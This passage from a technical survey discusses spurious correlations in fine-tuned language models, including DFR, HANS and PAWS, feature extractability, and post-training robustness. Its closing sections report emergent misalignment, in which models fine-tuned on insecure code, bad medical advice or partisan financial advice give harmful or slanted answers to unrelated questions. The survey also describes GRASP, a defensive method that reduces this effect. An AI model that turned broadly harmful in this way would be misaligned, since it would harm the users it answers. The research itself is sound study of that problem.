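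CivilComments consists of online comments labelled as toxic or not. The spurious feature is whether a comment mentions any of eight identities, which cover gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. The link between this feature and toxicity is weak, since 16% of the comments that mention an identity are toxic, compared with 8% of the others.

| Method | MultiNLI, worst group | MultiNLI, average | CivilComments, worst group | CivilComments, average |
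|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 65.9% | 82.8% | 55.6% | 92.1% |
| DFR | 74.7% | 82.1% | 70.1% | 87.2% |
| Group DRO | 77.7% | 81.4% | 69.9% | 88.9% |

DFR matches group DRO on the comments but scores 3 points lower on MultiNLI. Izmailov and colleagues found a much smaller difference on MultiNLI. Group DRO scored 73.5% with its own head and 73.3% with a new one, while ERM with a new head scored 72.6%.

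The gain on CivilComments may have little to do with identity mentions. Only 11% of the training comments are toxic, so an ordinary head tends to classify ambiguous comments as non-toxic. In Izmailov and colleagues' four-group version of the task, DFR raised ERM's worst-group accuracy from 61.0% to 78.8%. Training with equal class weights and early stopping reached 78.9% without a new head. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from shifting the threshold between the classes, as with the skin lesions.

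In a harsher version of the task that tests the features better, Kirichenko and colleagues trained BERT only on toxic comments that mention an identity and harmless comments that do not, so the shortcut was always right. Worst-group accuracy fell to 8.4%. Fitting a new head to balanced training comments raised it to 66.5%, within 4 points of DFR on the usual network. BERT could evidently still represent toxicity, even though it never needed to distinguish toxicity from identity during this training. The experiment has no baseline for BERT before fine-tuning, so it does not show how much of this ability came from pretraining.

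### Why the repair is smaller on MultiNLI

DFR reduced the gap between average and worst-group accuracy from 23 points to about 1 on Waterbirds, but only from 17 points to 7 on MultiNLI. A shortage of balanced data is unlikely to be the main reason for the smaller reduction, because the smallest MultiNLI validation group has 613 pairs, which gives a balanced set of 3,678. That is about seven times as many examples as on Waterbirds.

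One reason may be that the shortcut lowers accuracy less to begin with. When Kirichenko and colleagues left the rare groups out of BERT's training data, worst-group accuracy was 66.0%, almost the same as when those groups were included. A network that treated every negation word as a sign of contradiction would have scored close to zero. Many of the remaining errors probably come from the difficulty of the sentences, which reweighting the existing features cannot remove.

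Negation is also part of the task, which may be why whitening brought no clear gain on MultiNLI either. The head should not treat the word "no" by itself as evidence of a contradiction, but the network has to work out how "no" changes the meaning of the sentence, whereas a network classifying birds never has to interpret the background.

Better language models helped more than a new head did. Izmailov and colleagues compared two sizes of BERT with two sizes of DeBERTa, a later model of the same general type. The table shows worst-group accuracies on MultiNLI, where guessing among the three labels scores about 33%.

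| Model | New head before fine-tuning | Original head after fine-tuning | New head after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 37.4% | 66.1% | 73.8% |
| BERT large | 34.4% | 70.6% | 76.6% |
| DeBERTa base | 58.5% | 80.4% | 82.3% |
| DeBERTa large | 61.8% | 81.2% | 84.8% |

DeBERTa large with its original head scored more than 7 points higher than BERT base with a new head. The new head also helped DeBERTa large less, adding 3.6 points compared with 7.7 for BERT base.

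### Where the core feature came from

Unlike on Waterbirds, fine-tuning on the biased data alone greatly improved the features. Before fine-tuning, a linear head on BERT could hardly decode the core feature, which is how two sentences are related. Afterwards it could do so fairly well.

BERT did much worse without pretraining. When Izmailov and colleagues trained it from random weights, average accuracy was 59.1%, and worst-group accuracy was 26.0% with the original head and 45.4% with a new one. The usual pretrained BERT scored 82.3%, 66.1% and 73.8% on the same measures. A version pretrained on Wikipedia in many languages reached 72% worst-group accuracy after DFR, so the choice of pretraining text mattered much less than whether the model was pretrained at all.

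Pretraining and fine-tuning therefore each contributed something the other could not. BERT most likely learned about words and grammar during pretraining, then learned during fine-tuning to use that knowledge to compare two sentences. The head reads only a single summary vector, so the low scores before fine-tuning do not show that the rest of the network lacked the information.

The experiment also measured how well a linear classifier could detect the negation words from each network's representations. Worst-group accuracy was 94.9% for the network trained from random weights and 83.6% for the pretrained BERT, so the network that was worse at the real task represented the shortcut more clearly. Fine-tuning had raised BERT's accuracy from 69.9%, which shows that the network could learn the core feature without discarding the spurious one.

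### Learning from a few counterexamples

Before DFR, researchers mostly studied shortcuts in text by looking at models' behaviour. They fine-tuned a model on a standard dataset and tested it on a "challenge set" of examples where the shortcut fails. On some of these sets, pretrained models did better than models without pretraining, which suggested that pretraining alone protected against shortcuts.

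Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, found a narrower explanation. They studied another shortcut in MultiNLI, where the first sentence usually implies the second when the two share most of their words. The challenge set HANS contains pairs that break this pattern. For example, "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" contains every word of "The manager saw the tourists" but does not imply it.

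They also studied question pairs from the website Quora, where the task is to tell whether two questions mean the same thing. The challenge set, PAWS, swaps words to change the meaning, as in "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?" RoBERTa in the table has the same design as BERT but was trained on about ten times as much text.

| Model | MultiNLI | HANS | Quora | PAWS |
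|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base, random weights | 67.9% | 49.9% | 83.0% | 40.6% |
| BERT base | 84.5% | 62.5% | 90.8% | 36.1% |
| BERT large | 86.2% | 71.4% | 91.3% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa base | 87.4% | 74.1% | 91.5% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa large | 89.1% | 77.1% | 89.0% | 39.5% |

MultiNLI's training data contains 727 pairs (about 0.2%) of the HANS kind, in which the second sentence uses only words from the first but does not follow from it. To test whether such pairs mattered, Tu and colleagues took the pairs whose second sentence does not follow from the first and removed those with the most words in common. Accuracy on HANS fell steadily as more pairs were removed. With 6.4% removed, most pretrained models did no better than guessing, though RoBERTa large did slightly better than the rest. Removing the same number of random pairs had no such effect.

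If the 6.4% refers to the whole training set, it amounts to about 25,000 pairs, so the models must also have learned from many pairs with high but incomplete overlap. Pretraining let them learn more from the exceptions in the data, but not infer an exception they had never seen. This is to be expected if pretraining had already supplied much of the grammar.

Pretraining brought little or no improvement on PAWS, even though the Quora data contain 247 pairs of the PAWS kind. PAWS sentences are more complex than those in HANS and longer, averaging 20.7 words compared with 9.2. When Tu and colleagues trained directly on 11,990 challenge examples of each kind, every model soon reached 100% on HANS but had difficulty reaching about 90% on PAWS. A few hundred examples may therefore be enough for a model to learn some exceptions but far too few for others.

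The rare pairs also took longer to learn. Accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI pairs levelled off after about three passes through the data, while accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. Stopping training when average accuracy stops improving would miss most of this gain. But early stopping helped group DRO, so the best time to stop seems to depend on the method and on whether the core feature is still being learned.

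None of these models received a new head, so the HANS results do not show whether their representations lacked the grammatical information or their heads did not use it.

### Which feature a pretrained model prefers

A model may represent a feature long before it tends to rely on it. Warstadt and colleagues, in *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020), separated these two stages by pretraining RoBERTa from scratch on between 1 million and 1 billion words. They then fine-tuned each model on 20 tasks that could each be solved using either a linguistic feature, such as the form of the main verb, or a surface feature, such as whether a particular word appeared. Both features predicted every training label, so they used test examples to determine which one the model had adopted.

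The models learned to represent the linguistic features from fairly little text but still relied more on the surface ones. Only the public RoBERTa, pretrained on about 30 billion words, used the linguistic features with some regularity. So more pretraining can change which feature an ordinary head relies on even after the core feature has become decodable, as with the larger DINOv2 models.

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, asked why fine-tuned models often behave as if they lacked the rich linguistic features that probes detect in pretrained models. Their explanation combines how easily each feature can be extracted from the pretrained representation with how much evidence the fine-tuning data contain against the shortcut.

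They used minimum description length to measure how easily a feature can be extracted. Suppose a probe has to predict 1,000 yes-or-no labels in batches, learning from each batch before it predicts the next. Without any useful information, recording the labels takes 1,000 bits. If the feature is easy to extract, the probe soon predicts nearly all the labels, and the total may be under 100 bits. If the feature is hard to extract, the probe needs several hundred examples before it predicts well, so the total is much higher. Both probes may end with the same accuracy, so accuracy alone would not show the difference.

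Lovering and colleagues then fine-tuned models on data in which a target feature determined the label, and varied how often the shortcut appeared without that feature. The easier the target feature was to extract relative to the shortcut, the fewer of these counterexamples the model needed to prefer it. They write that a model that can extract a structural feature as easily as a word's identity may need little or no explicit evidence to prefer the structural feature. They note that the relationship may not be causal, since they did not make a feature easier to extract and then measure the effect.

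Two later results show why behaviour and representation need separate tests. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) applied the same measure to the negation and word-overlap shortcuts and reported that training methods designed to stop models from using a shortcut made the shortcut easier to extract. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extended Lovering and colleagues' finding to reinforcement learning, which trains a model with rewards instead of labelled answers. It also describes work by Tang and colleagues, who found that language models pick up spurious correlations from examples in a prompt. A prompt does not change the model's weights, so it cannot erase a core feature, but it can lead the model to use a spurious one instead.

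### Spurious patterns in post-training

Current language models usually write answers instead of choosing among a few labels. Developers turn a pretrained model into an assistant through further training called post-training. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) tests three post-training methods on Meta's Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce good answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it to favour a good answer over a bad one. KTO, a related method, learns from answers marked as good or bad.

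They put a spurious pattern into 10% or 90% of the training examples. In some datasets, the good answers contained an irrelevant marker, such as a particular word or a date, that the bad ones lacked. In others, the good answers covered only a narrow range, such as the numbers from 1 to 5. The table shows how accuracy on test questions without these restrictions, averaged over the three model sizes, changed when the share of training examples with the pattern rose from 10% to 90%.

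| Task and pattern in the good answers | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: marker word | 55% → 57% | 78% → 78% | 80% → 81% |
| Maths: answers from 1 to 5 | 54% → 64% | 79% → 78% | 80% → 75% |
| Questions on a document: marker word | 47% → 47% | 31% → 31% | 31% → 31% |
| Questions on a document: date | 40% → 42% | 31% → 30% | 30% → 32% |
| Questions on a document: answer late in the text | 44% → 32% | 31% → 30% | 30% → 29% |
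| Questions on a document: always "no answer" | 47% → 11% | 31% → 28% | 31% → 20% |
| Following instructions: only three words allowed | 39% → 33% | 40% → 37% | 38% → 40% |

Two more instruction tasks were too hard to be informative, with average accuracy no higher than 13%.

The marker words and dates, which are most similar to the background in a bird photo, did almost no harm. The largest loss came from training the model to reply "no answer" to nearly everything. This is closer to teaching the model a different task than to teaching it a shortcut, and the model may still have been able to find the answers.

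Shuieh and colleagues conclude that DPO and KTO are often more robust in maths and that SFT is better for questions about documents. But the methods also differed in how much they trained the models. SFT made three passes through the data with a learning rate of 0.00002, while DPO and KTO made one pass with rates of 0.000003 and 0.000005. At 10%, DPO scored about 31% on the document questions whichever pattern the data contained, as if training had barely changed the model. DPO may appear robust partly because of this lighter training. The comparison does not include scores for the original Llama models, which would help to check this explanation.

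### Removing new reliance on a shared factor

In some fine-tuning data, the spurious feature is present in every example. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code and found that it became broadly misaligned, giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Training on the same code presented as teaching material did not have this effect. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, explain this as a spurious correlation between the task of writing the code and a latent factor, the malicious persona behind it.

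Their method, GRASP, looks for the factor without labels. It uses LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weight matrices and adds a small learned update Δ*W* to each of them. If every example pushes the model towards the same persona, these pushes add up along one direction. A varied task spreads its pushes over many directions, so the largest component of Δ*W* should belong to the persona. In the simplest case, the method has three steps:

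1. Fine-tune the model normally and find the unit vectors *u* and *v* that describe the largest component of each update (its top singular vectors).
2. Discard the updates and start again from the pretrained model.
3. Fine-tune again, but remove the part of each gradient *g* that lies along this component, replacing *g* with *g* − ⟨*g*, *uv*ᵀ⟩*uv*ᵀ.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues proved that, with enough data, the overlap between the direction found and the true one is at least

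1 − 2*M*/(*A*√*r*)

where *A* is the average strength of the push towards the persona, *M* is the strength of the task's average push, and *r* is the number of directions over which the task spreads. If *A* is five times *M* and *r* is 25, the overlap is at least 0.92, where 1 would be perfect. If the task is simple or the persona weak, the bound guarantees nothing, and the method could remove part of the task instead.

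The three datasets used to test GRASP were chosen to fit these assumptions. After ordinary fine-tuning on insecure code, a model with 32 billion parameters gave misaligned answers to general questions 4.0% of the time, excluding incoherent answers. With GRASP, it gave none and kept most of its performance on the training task, writing vulnerable code in 92.3% of tests compared with 93.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. A version of GRASP that used labelled answers to find the direction had a misalignment rate of 0.6% after one pass through the data and 3.3% after two.

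In a much smaller model trained on bad medical advice, GRASP reduced misaligned answers from 2.7% to 0.5%, a difference of fewer than 20 answers out of 800. The model followed the style of the medical data as closely as before. Deleting the direction from the model's activations when it answered lowered the rate to 0.3%, but the model then followed the style much less closely and refused more questions. This suggests the pretrained model also used the direction for legitimate purposes, which is why GRASP blocks only new reliance on it.

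The last dataset contained financial advice from Reddit, mostly by right-leaning authors. Fine-tuning on it raised the probability of a right-leaning answer on unrelated political topics from 0.34 to 0.47, or to 0.40 with GRASP. It also lowered the score for the content of the model's financial advice, on a scale of 0 to 5, from 1.69 to 0.77, or to 0.99 with GRASP.

These results are consistent with the idea that fine-tuning can give one pretrained feature too much influence without destroying others. But GRASP acts on layers throughout the network, so its success does not show that the problem lies in the final layer. The method is also better suited to a factor present throughout the dataset than to a shortcut like negation, which appears in only 7% of MultiNLI's training pairs.

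Izmailov and colleagues tested whether the intended feature remained decodable from BERT and DeBERTa after biased fine-tuning, but neither Shuieh and colleagues nor Gilligan-Lee and colleagues ran such a test. The "no answer" experiment would be a good place for one. A probe could test whether the fine-tuned Llama still represents which part of a document answers the question, with the same probe on the original model as a baseline. If the probe scored equally well on both, the fine-tuned model would still represent this information and would only have stopped using it.
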